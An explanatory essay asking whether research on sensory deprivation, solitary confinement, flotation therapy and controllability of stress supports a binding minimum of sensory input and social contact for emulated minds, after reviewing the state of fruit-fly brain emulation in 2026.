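# Minimum sensory input and social contact for emulated minds: what research on sensory deprivation and solitary confinement supports

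## Emulated minds, isolation and the idea of a binding minimum

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human or any other mammal. Philosophers and neuroscientists still debate them, partly because a good enough emulation might have experiences, and if it can suffer, the people who run it can harm it. Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of emulation, proposes treating an emulation as if it had the same mental properties as its original.

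Leaving an emulation alone might harm it. Long isolation seems to be bad for people and for social animals, though researchers still dispute how bad and why, and some rules limit it. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules, for example, forbid holding a prisoner for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact for longer than 15 days in a row. An emulation that runs with no senses connected and nobody to talk to would be more isolated than any prisoner, so there might be reason to set a minimum amount of sensory input and social contact for emulations too. Research on people and animals may not support such a rule as clearly as it first seems to.

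### Emulation, simulation and what software adds

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts a distinction that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that led to them. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the same causal dynamics. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

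The distinction matters here because the evidence on isolation is evidence about brains. If a model works the way a brain works, findings about what darkness or solitude does to brains might also apply to it. That reasoning doesn't extend to a model that writes like a lonely person because it was trained on diaries, whatever else one might think about its welfare.

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the biological brain in activity, behaviour and response to disturbance. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as a quantitative question, separate from whether a model qualifies as an emulation, so an emulation can have low fidelity. Such an emulation might bear solitude better or worse than its original, and we could not tell which from the human data. Embodiment means connecting the emulation to a virtual or robotic body, so that its actions change what it senses. Without a body, the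 emulation receives whatever values the operator writes into its sensory neurons, and nothing it does affects them.

The remaining concepts arise because an emulation is a program. An operator can save its complete state as a checkpoint, restart it from there, or start several copies that all remember the same past. The operator can also pause it. Subjective time is time as it passes for the emulation, measured in the simulated time of its brain, and it stops during a pause. A paused emulation therefore does not experience the wait, although it may find on resuming that a year has passed for everyone else.

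How long isolation lasts for an emulation also depends on its speed factor, the number of seconds of subjective time per second of wall-clock time (time outside the computer). Suppose somebody leaves an emulation running without input at a speed factor of 100 from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours of wall-clock time, but 6,300 hours, or more than eight months, for the emulation.

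### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The nearest thing to an emulated animal is a virtual fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of it walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross made a very strong claim about it: "It is a copy of a biological brain" (quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*). The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

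Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons (press reports give 125,000) and roughly 50 million connections. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The brain and body interact in a loop that runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes its response. A few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, set simple commands such as "turn" or "go forward", and controllers trained to imitate real flies convert these into leg movements. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

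Eon Systems supplies its emulated fly with only a small subset of a real fly's senses. Visual signals reach the brain model, but the company describes them as somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. The model uses only a handful of a real fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. Learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely absent. Zanichelli and colleagues put full plasticity (connections that grow, strengthen and disappear), neurons with several compartments and interacting chemical signalling systems at the emulation end of their scale. By that standard, Eon's fly is still some way towards the simulation end.

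It is also unclear how much the fly's wiring contributes to the behavior in the video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a virtual fly body to a model of a nematode worm's nervous system and successfully trained the combination to walk. A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that a fly's brain controls the body. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected in Eon's way might do as well. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded that the simulation is not a complete copy, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

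On 3 September 2026, Google Research and Janelia announced a complete connectome, or map of which neurons connect to which, of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. The announcement, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, improved the data available for emulation. The map contains 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so one can trace a path from the senses to the nerves that move the legs. A group led from Harvard and Princeton had already published a map joining a fly's brain and nerve cord in June, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports, but the September map is the first complete one of a male.

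Within three days a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, was using the simulated fly brain to play the video game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity works the controls. In a post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduces, Wormuth explained that the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a training signal when the player takes damage. Qubit notes that the fly still played poorly after several thousand rounds. Others followed with Beat Saber, Minecraft and Super Mario 64. In *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, Leong (2026) describes Mario hopping about and running into walls. Wormuth later gave his fly 100 dollars to trade bitcoin, and it was up one dollar after a day. A gain activates fifteen reward neurons, and a loss activates two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli.

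Some people found this disturbing, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains are not conscious and that nothing is being tormented. As part of his case, he notes that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration admits that it is overtrained on one track and makes little use of the visual input. In other projects, the developer trains a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program produces the behaviour.

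The rest of his argument is about the connectome, which gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in their 2024 brain model, which Eon built on, by giving every neuron the same parameters and scaling every connection by a single constant that they found by trial and error.

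These are good reasons to think that the demonstrations are bad copies of flies. They probably feel nothing either, but that conclusion needs a premise about what feeling depends on. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the writer Matt Webb (2026) agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but he still feels "moral queasiness" about it. One reason is that it derives from a living animal. If nobody takes that seriously for a fly, he asks, what happens when the source is a cat or a human baby? The other is that it may turn out to be an ancestor of software that does feel. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he wants people to practise some respect while little is at stake.

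Before the September map, participants in a thread that Braathen began on the Effective Altruism Forum had discussed whether Eon's fly could feel pleasure and pain, and what conditions would be ideal for it. One leaned towards thinking it could, but became much less confident after reading Eon's own post. Qubit reports that in September somebody felt sorry enough for the game-playing flies to build them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

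No emulation of a mouse or a human exists as of December 2026. The most impressive mouse model runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, it covers only the cortex, and its builders assembled it from databases rather than from the brain of any one mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped by September 2025 was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. People had fully checked 104 neurons in the human sample of similar size.

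Any minimum written now for emulated mammals would come before the emulations themselves, and forecasts of when those will arrive vary. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts a full mouse connectome about five years and $100 million away, and a running emulation of a human brain probably a few decades away. A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), still has five years of data collection ahead.

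### What makes a minimum binding

A binding minimum is a level of sensory input or social contact below which nobody may run an emulation, whatever the benefit, except in listed cases. The level for sensory input is the sensory minimum, and the level for social contact is the contact minimum.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a promising epilepsy drug on an emulated mouse by running it for thirty subjective days in darkness and silence, because every sensory signal adds noise to the measurement. Under a guideline, the laboratory should avoid this unless it has a good reason, and testing the drug gives it one. A duty to maximise welfare requires the best surroundings the laboratory can provide for the mouse, not just adequate ones, but if the patients' welfare also counts, the duty may favour the experiment. A binding minimum prohibits the experiment unless it falls under an exception written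 beforehand, but requires nothing more once the minimum is met.

A rigid minimum blocks harmless and useful research if it is set too high. If it is set too low, it officially permits harmful treatment, and operators may well aim only to meet it. These risks are worth accepting only where case-by-case judgement is likely to go wrong, and there is some reason to expect that with isolation.

An emulation receives only the input its operator supplies. A prisoner in a bare cell still has a heartbeat, an aching back, meals and footsteps in the corridor, and nobody had to plan these as sensory input. An emulation has no senses by default, and somebody has to build and pay for each one. Before Eon Systems added a body to Shiu's model of the fly brain, the model's only sensory input was the activity that researchers switched on in chosen neurons. Even with the body, Eon says, its team set by hand,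 and somewhat arbitrarily, how strongly a stimulus should drive a neuron. An operator can save money by leaving a sense out, and the same operator would judge whether the emulation needs it. The emulation can complain only through a channel that the operator has built.

An emulation without input does not necessarily experience emptiness. A network of simple integrate-and-fire neurons with no input and no built-in background activity falls silent, and it is hard to see what there would be to protect. Living brains, however, stay active in the dark. The worry therefore concerns low-input states, periods in which an emulation is running but receives far less sensory input than its biological original would. It grows as fidelity improves, so it is slight for today's fly emulations but could be serious for an accurate emulation of a person.

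### Low input, monotony, lack of company and lack of control

People use "isolation" for several conditions that tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one causes the harm. Low sensory input means little light, sound or touch reaches the senses. Monotonous input may be plentiful, but it hardly varies or has no pattern, like a steady hiss or an evenly lit blank wall. Lack of company means having no other mind to interact with. Lack of control means the subject cannot change or end the situation.

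Low sensory input, lack of company and lack of control can occur separately. A person in a flotation tank has very little input and no company, but can get out. A solo sailor has no company but an uncomfortable amount of input. A prisoner who shares a cell with a hostile stranger has some company but almost no control. Solitary confinement usually combines monotony, lack of company and lack of control, but the amount of input varies, since some prison wings are very loud. A study that compares isolated prisoners with others therefore can't by itself show that the isolated prisoners needed more light or sound.

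These conditions can vary even more independently in emulations, because the operator can set each one separately. If an operator plays a recorded film into the visual neurons of an emulation that has no body, the emulation gets rich, varied input but has no control over it, since nothing it does changes the next frame. Eon's fly has a little control, because walking changes what it tastes, but its range of input is very narrow. An operator could also give an emulation constant conversation and no way to end it.

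What a rule should require depends on which of these causes the harm. If low input does, the rule could set a sensory minimum, such as a share of normal sensory activity. If monotony does, a minimum quantity won't help, and the rule has to require variety. If lack of company does, a detailed but empty world would be as bad for the emulation as a dark one. Lack of control has no obvious place in a minimum that covers only sensory input and social contact. If it explains most of the harm, an operator could meet both requirements and still harm the emulation.

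The first question is whether the findings on people and animals justify any binding minimum for emulations, given how different an emulation's situation is and how mixed the evidence may be. If they do, the second question is what the minimum should require: how much input and how varied, how much contact and with whom, over how much subjective time, and with which exceptions.

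## Reading the sensory deprivation experiments

Most of what psychologists know about people with very little sensory input comes from laboratory experiments that began at McGill University in Montreal in 1951. The McGill results, which Bexton, Heron and Scott first published in 1954, are still the most famous. Later laboratories had more trouble reproducing them than any other results, so it helps to know exactly what the experimenters did.

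### Goggles, tanks and domes

Donald Hebb, who directed the McGill programme, had two practical reasons for it, according to Zubek's *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972). One was "brainwashing", a word people began using during the Korean War. The other was lapses of attention during monotonous work such as watching a radar screen.

A student lay day and night on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle, doing nothing. Frosted goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs covered his forearms and reached past his fingertips, and he heard only a steady noise such as the hum of a fan. The experimenters fed him when he asked. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* gives the wage as $20 and reports that some students still quit after one day, while others lasted six.

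The students said they couldn't concentrate. They became bored, restless and childish in their humour, lost their temper over trifles, and sometimes brooded over imaginary injustices. They scored worse on verbal fluency, anagrams and number problems, but could repeat strings of digits as well as before. Most also hallucinated. About two thirds reported lights, dots or geometric shapes, and the rest saw whole scenes that they could not stop at will, such as one in Time's account of gigantic false teeth floating down a river on a raft.

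When the students came out of the cubicle, walls seemed to bulge and draw back, and the experimenter seemed to shrink and grow. This usually passed within half an hour, but after six days in the cubicle some distortions lasted for 24 hours. The students also became more inclined to believe in ghosts and clairvoyance after hearing recorded arguments for them, and they asked for more and more of some very dull recordings, such as stock market reports and sermons for children.

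The subjects showed much less physical change. Six had no consistent change in blood pressure or body temperature over four days, and nine others did not consistently excrete more adrenal stress hormones over six days.

Lilly (1956), in *Mental effects of reduction of ordinary levels of physical stimuli*, presented a stricter method, immersing the subject in water. In the version Zubek describes, the subject wears only an opaque mask, lies in a large tank of slowly flowing water at 34.5°C, and tries not to move. He can still hear his own breathing and heartbeat. Nobody lasts much longer than about eight hours, so researchers can't use immersion to study the effects of days or weeks of deprivation. Endurance depended on more than the water, since more suggestible subjects stayed longer in one immersion study, and telling subjects how much time had passed helped in another.

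From 1959, John Zubek's laboratory at the University of Manitoba isolated volunteers for one to fourteen days in a chamber with a translucent dome. Staff passed in food and tests through a double hatch in the floor so that they didn't meet the subject. According to the magazine Canada's History, more than 500 people took part over fifteen years.

No volunteer at Manitoba saw the walls appear to bulge, even after fourteen days of diffuse light and steady noise. But by then the volunteers' alpha rhythm, a regular electrical rhythm at the back of the brain, had slowed by between 0.26 and 3.56 cycles per second, and some abnormalities remained ten days later. Many volunteers could not settle down to study or other work afterwards, for 3.5 days on average and eight at most. Those whose rhythm slowed more tended to stay unmotivated for longer (a rank correlation of 0.67).

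### Too little input and input without pattern

In the McGill experiments, students wore goggles and heard a humming fan, which gave them monotonous, unpatterned input. Darkness and silence instead reduce the amount of input. Zubek compared the two conditions and found that they have different effects.

| Measure, as Zubek reports it | Darkness and silence | Diffuse light and steady noise |
|---|---|---|
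| Thinking, same tests over 7 days | Worse only on memory for nonsense syllables | Worse on arithmetic, number reasoning, verbal fluency, spatial visualisation, abstract reasoning and recognising figures |
| Slowing of the alpha rhythm after 7 days | 0.85 cycles per second | 1.21 cycles per second |
| Sensitivity to pain | 42% higher after 4 days | Lower after 7 days |
| Hallucinations | Less frequent | More frequent |
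| Volunteers who quit | About a third | About a third |

Some of these comparisons are weak. The two pain results come from different laboratories, which used different methods on different parts of the body, and steady noise is known to dull pain. The hallucination studies varied so much in length and procedure that Zubek did not think they could be compared directly. The thinking tests and the alpha rhythm are better evidence, because the same laboratory used the same measures and kept the length of deprivation the same. The unpatterned input did more harm on both.

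If a sensory minimum were based only on the amount of input, fog and a loud hiss would therefore count as better than darkness, although they seem to be worse for human thinking.

A group at the University of Pittsburgh kept subjects without stimulation for up to two days, then gave them a device that produced series of lights or sounds. The longer the deprivation had lasted, the more they used it. They mainly wanted information, meaning roughly lights or sounds they could not predict, and cared less about how complex the series were. They also seemed to prefer an intermediate amount of information.

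Movement may matter too. When Zubek had volunteers exercise during a week of unpatterned input, their problems with thinking and coordination almost disappeared, and their alpha rhythm slowed by only 0.60 cycles per second instead of 1.21. But the same proportion quit, so exercise apparently didn't make the situation much easier to tolerate. An emulation without a body would have no equivalent of exercise.

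### Symptoms without deprivation

All of this assumes that the deprivation caused the effects, but Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that the experimenters caused some of them. A subject who has signed a frightening release form and been shown a panic button has good reason to expect something terrible. Orne called such cues "demand characteristics", meaning everything about an experiment from which a subject can infer how he is supposed to react.

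To test this, they kept the cues without the deprivation. Twenty male students were each paid two dollars an hour to spend four hours alone in a small, well-lit room with a desk, two comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. The students could walk about, and they could hear voices, traffic and birdsong. They could also pass the time by adding up columns of numbers.

Ten participants met an experimenter in a white coat, who asked whether they had a history of dizziness or fainting. A tray of drugs and instruments labelled "Emergency Tray" stood in plain view. They signed a form releasing the hospital from legal responsibility, were told that a physician was available, and had a red button in the room marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met the experimenter in business clothes and were told that they were the control group for a sensory deprivation study. They had no tray or button,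 but could knock on the window if they wanted to leave. Both groups were asked to report any hallucinations or disorientation.

Orne and Scheibe gave everyone ten tests that had detected effects of sensory deprivation in earlier studies. The tests produced fourteen scores, and the frightened group did worse on thirteen of them. Six of the differences were statistically significant at a lenient threshold of 10%, and a combined analysis of all fourteen scores gave a p-value of 0.001. The frightened students also reported more symptoms. Some said that the walls were wavering or that objects on the desk were moving. The group became restless after the first hour and gave the experimenters an impression "of almost being tortured". One student pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons.

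The experiment was small and had some obvious weaknesses. The experimenter who dressed for the part also did the interviews, so he knew which group each person was in. The study also had no neutral group. The controls had been told, in effect, that they were there to show that nothing happens, which may have suppressed symptoms that four hours alone would otherwise produce, though one of them was upset enough to knock on the window three minutes before the end. The difference between the groups therefore shows the combined effect of the expectations given to both, and we can't tell how much of it came from the red button.

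Orne and Scheibe point out that their data don't show what a real reduction in input does. But their result means that a symptom can't be attributed to low input just because deprived subjects have it and undisturbed controls don't. Several laboratories, including Zubek's, had used panic buttons, and another had used the release form that Orne and Scheibe copied. The criticism is most damaging to short studies and to findings that rely on self-report. It is less damaging to physiological findings, since a panic button seems unlikely to slow someone's alpha rhythm for ten days.

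They also did not think their subjects were pretending. The discomfort was probably real, and the cues had caused it. If so, a mind can be miserable in an adequate environment because of what someone told it beforehand, and no sensory minimum would prevent this.

### What larger and later studies changed

Suggestion is an unlikely explanation for the McGill hallucinations. Neither the students nor the experimenters expected them, and Zubek notes that later laboratories, which did expect them, found fewer. It remains unclear why McGill's results were so extreme. Zubek thought that some peculiar combination of procedure, personality and motivation must have produced them, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

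The largest controlled study came from the US Army. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), Myers, Murphy and colleagues randomly picked 176 of 401 volunteer soldiers to spend four days alone in dark, soundproof cubicles. An equal number of controls lived almost normally on the base. Because of the random selection, the groups should have been alike at the start. But the isolated men also had a liquid diet, no cigarettes and hardly anything to do except lie in bed, so the study measures the effect of all these conditions together, not of darkness alone.

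Sixty-five of the 176 men (37%) asked to leave early, most of them on the second or third day. They complained mainly of tedium and being unable to sleep any more. In the later runs, the researchers asked the men after four hours to guess the time. Those who eventually left early thought on average that nearly eight hours had passed, so even people with biological brains can overestimate elapsed time by a factor of almost two.

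Myers and colleagues tried to test Orne's objection. They put 120 other soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour and asked them to predict how four days would feel. If the isolated men had reported only what anyone would expect, the predictions should have matched their reports. The predictions were right in only five of 23 areas and flatly wrong in eight. The researchers' conclusion that excessive cooperation could not have produced their findings seems too strong. The same soldiers predicted the isolated men's general mood almost perfectly, and a guess made after thirty minutes doesn't show how cues affect somebody who has been lying in the dark for three days. Still, the test makes it unlikely that expectation explains the detailed pattern of complaints.

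The reported rate of hallucinations depended largely on how researchers defined them. Zubek reports that Weinstein and his colleagues kept 71 people in darkness and silence for three days and counted hallucinations in three ways. When they asked only whether people had seen anything, such as lights, spots or familiar objects, 74% said yes. The figure fell to 23% when they required that the person could not control the image, and to 2% when the image also had to seem real, at least at first. These differences in definition explain most of the conflict between laboratories. The long studies at Princeton and Manitoba used a strict definition and found few hallucinations, while short studies accepted whatever people saw "before their eyes" and found many.

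Myers and colleagues made a comparison that earlier researchers had missed. After only a brief time in the dark, their controls reported images as often and as vividly as the isolated subjects did. Seeing things may be a normal response to darkness that doesn't require long isolation or increase with it.

Newer experiments fit this fairly well. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study in which people reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after 15 minutes in a deprivation chamber. People who already tended to hallucinate in everyday life had much more perceptual distortion than the others. The researchers had given participants a panic button, as Orne and Scheibe did in their 1964 experiment. A 2004 study used no chamber and induced visual hallucinations in healthy people by blindfolding them for 96 hours, so blocking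 one sense can be enough.

Later results on thinking were also less alarming. Peter Suedfeld, who worked on deprivation at Princeton, proposed that the effect depends on how open-ended a task is. He expected people to do as well or better on well-practised tasks with one right answer, but worse on tasks that require them to organise their own thoughts. In his experiments, people's memory for meaningful material improved over the first 24 hours of darkness and silence and then declined. But when he asked people to make up a detailed story about a scene, their stories were at least a third shorter after a day of deprivation. Suedfeld explained this by treating deprivation as a drive, like hunger, where the same moderate amount improves performance on simple tasks and impairs it on difficult ones. Zubek objected that this explanation ignores the length and kind of deprivation.

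### Interrogation and the end of the long experiments

Sensory deprivation research was linked to interrogation from the beginning. Hebb wanted to understand brainwashing, and Myers and colleagues started their programme partly because of reports about American prisoners in Korea. Intelligence agencies supported much of the field, and within about fifteen years it was implicated in cases of torture and abuse. Zubek was one of the last researchers still doing long experiments, and an account published by the Canadian Journalism Foundation ties his work directly to the CIA's interrogation methods.

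The laboratory evidence is incomplete. In 1972 Zubek was still asking for a study that tested the same people repeatedly during a long isolation, to find out which symptoms level off after a day or two and which keep getting worse. Deriving a time limit from the experiments would require that information. The long experiments also stopped at about two weeks, and nearly all of them allowed some contact with the experimenter. That contact may have affected the results. In a Soviet study of fifteen days alone in a pressure chamber, a hormone measure of stress rose under total social isolation but did not rise in experiments with some communication.

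### Effects that survive the criticism, and effects that don't

These hold up reasonably well, either because several laboratories found them or because expectation is a poor explanation for them:

- People dislike it, and about a third leave. The proportion was similar for planned stays of 2, 4, 7 and 14 days in North America, though all 23 men in a Japanese study of 18 hours finished. On the Army's stress scale, where 0 is "wonderful" and 83 is "frightened", isolated men in the main series averaged 50 and controls 24. An hour after release the isolated men were down to 29.
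- Restlessness during the day increases over four days, according to motion sensors under the beds as well as the men's own reports.
- The wish for something to listen to grows for at least six days, even if all that is available is stock market reports.
- Open-ended thinking gets worse after about a day. Nobody has shown that this lasts much beyond the isolation.
- Hand-eye coordination is worse for several hours after release. Two hours after four days in the dark, soldiers scored 14% lower than controls on a test of mechanical skill, although part of that gap existed before.
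- The alpha rhythm slows, by about one cycle per second after a week, and stays abnormal in some people for at least ten days after two weeks of unpatterned input.
- People become easier to persuade. In the Army study this applied mainly to the less intelligent men. The McGill students' new belief in ghosts lasted more than two weeks, but it's unclear whether that is typical.
- Some senses become sharper. After a week in darkness with otherwise normal surroundings, people had better touch, hearing and smell, and most of these gains lasted for days.

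Laboratories in several countries tested people after three hours to two weeks of deprivation and did not replicate the reports that walls seemed to bulge, although a week of unpatterned input with the whole body immobilised did impair people's perception of depth and size. Vivid hallucinations that people take for real are rare. Isolation also did not cause a general collapse of the intellect. The isolated soldiers remembered digits better than the controls, and in a long, dull test they reacted at least as quickly to a tone that sounded only every few minutes.

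These experiments provide little evidence that sensory deprivation causes lasting psychological damage. The soldiers scored no higher on a standard anxiety scale after four days than before, and only one or two still felt tense the next day. But they had volunteered, the Army had screened them for psychiatric problems, and each knew he could leave by asking.

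## Separating the effect of low stimulation from the effect of having no choice

Most people who pay to float in a dark tank for an hour seem to enjoy it, and they can leave when they want. Perhaps low stimulation does little harm by itself, and people suffer when they haven't chosen it, don't know when it will end or can't stop it. If so, requiring a minimum level of sensory input would not address the main cause of the harm.

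### From sensory deprivation to REST

Peter Suedfeld came to believe that laboratory procedures had caused much of the distress in the early experiments. According to UBC's *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments*, he blamed the panic button, much as Orne and Scheibe did, and the restrictions on movement, which are stressful even when stimulation isn't reduced. He and Roderick Borrie replaced the term "sensory deprivation" with REST, short for restricted environmental stimulation technique (or therapy).

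REST has two main procedures. In chamber REST, a person lies on a bed in a dark, soundproof room, for 24 hours in some experiments. In flotation REST, the person floats in a shallow pool of skin-temperature water with enough Epsom salt to prevent sinking. Commercial floats usually last 45 to 90 minutes. Suedfeld's laboratory used the chamber to help people stop smoking, eat less and partly overcome a fear of snakes. It also tested whether floating improved dart throwing, basketball free throws and rowing.

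People who hate floating don't buy a second session, so the popularity of commercial tanks doesn't prove "the true positive nature of the general experience", as UBC claims it does. Discover's *Floating Away* mentions a 1997 analysis of well over 1,000 descriptions of sensory deprivation, in which more than 90% of subjects found it deeply relaxing, but those subjects had presumably also agreed to take part.

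### What the flotation trials measured

In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018), 50 people with anxiety disorders, 46 of whom also had depression, floated in a pool once for up to an hour. They could get out at any time, talk to the experimenter over an intercom, and switch a blue light on or off by waving an arm. All 50 felt less anxious afterwards. The average fall was 2.15 times the standard deviation of the changes (Cohen's d = 2.15), where 0.8 counts as large. Forty-eight stayed for almost the whole hour, although 11 of the 50 would have liked to get out sooner. One woman had a panic attack that got worse for twenty minutes, but she stayed in the pool and felt very calm by the end.

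The study had no control group, so it can't show what caused the fall in anxiety. Fifteen people never turned up for their appointment and another fifteen postponed it, which suggests many were nervous beforehand. Some of the improvement may be relief that the session was over. About half of the participants kept the light on for nearly the whole session, and their anxiety fell as much as that of the people who floated in the dark. People in the dark gained more serenity, but everyone had picked their own lighting, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the lighting from the effect of choosing it.

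Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, randomly assigned 50 people with generalised anxiety to twelve 45-minute floats or a waiting list. Afterwards, 37% of the floaters and 14% of the waiting group scored below the cut-off for the disorder. On a separate worry questionnaire, the figures were 12% and 18%. Everybody knew which group they were in. Each tank had an alarm button that nobody pressed, so a button doesn't have to frighten people the way it apparently did in Orne and Scheibe's experiment.

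Flotation trials are hard to blind because people notice whether they are floating. *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* compared a float with a nature film, which nobody could confuse. *Flotation Restricted Environmental Stimulation Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Loose, Manuel and colleagues, 2021) used a placebo in the same tank as the real float, but with less salt and shallower water, so that people rested on the heated bottom. The light stayed on and guitar music played. A cuff on the lower leg inflated about every four minutes, and participants had to rate their pain and relaxation about every ten minutes. None of them suspected that this wasn't real flotation.

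The trial enrolled 99 patients with chronic pain. Immediately after real floats, pain was 17 points lower on a 100-point scale and relaxation was 24 points higher. But Loose and colleagues saw similar changes after placebo floats, and follow-ups found no difference between the groups in pain, anxiety or depression. An hour of low stimulation may be harmless to people who can stop it, but it is doubtful that the low stimulation itself makes them feel better.

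Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, came closer to testing choice itself. They randomly assigned 75 people with anxiety and depression to six sessions in one of three conditions:

- an hour a week in the pool;
- an hour a week in a reclining chair in a dark, quiet room;
- pool sessions whose length (up to two hours) and spacing the participants chose.

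The people who chose their own schedule stayed for 75 minutes on average, compared with 53 in the fixed pool sessions. Sixteen per cent of them dropped out during the six sessions, compared with 24% of the fixed pool group and 32% of the chair group, but with 25 people per group these differences could easily be chance. They reported more relaxation and less joy than the fixed pool group. Choosing the schedule therefore made no clear difference. But the people on a fixed schedule could get out whenever they liked, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people can't leave.

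Garland and colleagues reported no serious adverse events, but this excludes a suicide attempt by one participant in the fixed pool group the night before a follow-up visit. The researchers did not class the attempt as serious because they judged it unrelated to floating and an emergency department decided against admitting the participant.

*Reduced Environmental Stimulation Therapy (REST) in methamphetamine use disorder* (Choquette, Garland and colleagues, December 2025) reports a trial in which people in residential addiction treatment had one session in a pool and one in a chair, in random order. Among the 58 who completed both, anxiety fell by about six points after each, on a scale from 20 to 80, so the pool again had no special effect. The chair room was neither dark nor soundproof, so the amount of input made little difference to anxiety in this trial. One participant had trouble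 breathing in the pool, stopped early and withdrew from the study.

All these people had volunteered for sessions of two hours at most. Some samples were even more selective. *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST* reports that 70% of participants had contemplative experiences at least monthly. In *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, a 2026 interview study, all seven people who reported seeing luminous phenomena meditated at least monthly. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how someone who dislikes silence would respond to being made to spend a month in it.

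### Experiments on control over unpleasant events

To test whether control matters, an experimenter has to keep the unpleasant event the same and change only whether the subject can stop it. *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* describes a way to do this that Seligman and Maier developed in the 1960s. Some animals can stop an electric shock. Each has a "yoked" partner that gets the same shocks but can't stop them, and a comparison group gets no shocks.

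*Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* describes a version with pairs of male rats. Each rat sits in a box with a wheel and receives 100 tail shocks over about two hours. When one rat turns its wheel far enough, the shock stops for both. Its partner's wheel has no effect. Both receive shocks of the same strength and timing, so a systematic difference in their later behaviour must come from whether they had control.

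Having control usually makes a difference. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* summarises animal studies in which animals that can't control a shock freeze more and later fail to learn how to escape when they could. Animals with control explore other animals more and learn better. Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, become active only if the animal can't control the shock.

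*Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug to switch off part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks they were given. The rats later behaved as if they had never had control. Control therefore helped only if this brain region could detect it. A low-fidelity emulation that lacks a working version of the region might get no benefit from having an exit.

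Maier and Seligman changed their theory in 2016. They now think passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn that they have control, not that they are helpless. If they are right, an exit helps most when the emulation has already tried it and found it works.

The results do not hold for every animal. *Animal models of major depression* points out that some rodents never become helpless, and Michael Baratta and colleagues reported in 2018 that control over shocks did not protect female rats. *Periaqueductal Grey differential modulation of Nucleus Accumbens and Basolateral Amygdala plasticity* claims that predictability and escapability matter more than what the unpleasant event is. That seems too strong for isolation, which lasts much longer than a shock and also takes away company.

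*From helplessness to controllability*, a 2023 review, includes only studies that compare physically identical stressors with and without control. No experiment on isolation appears to meet that standard. Comparing people in flotation tanks with prisoners doesn't meet it, because the two groups differ in much more than control. An experiment could isolate people in pairs and let one member of each pair decide when both come out, but an ethics committee would require that the other be free to withdraw too, which would give both of them control. The same requirement prevents researchers from randomly assigning people to months of involuntary isolation.

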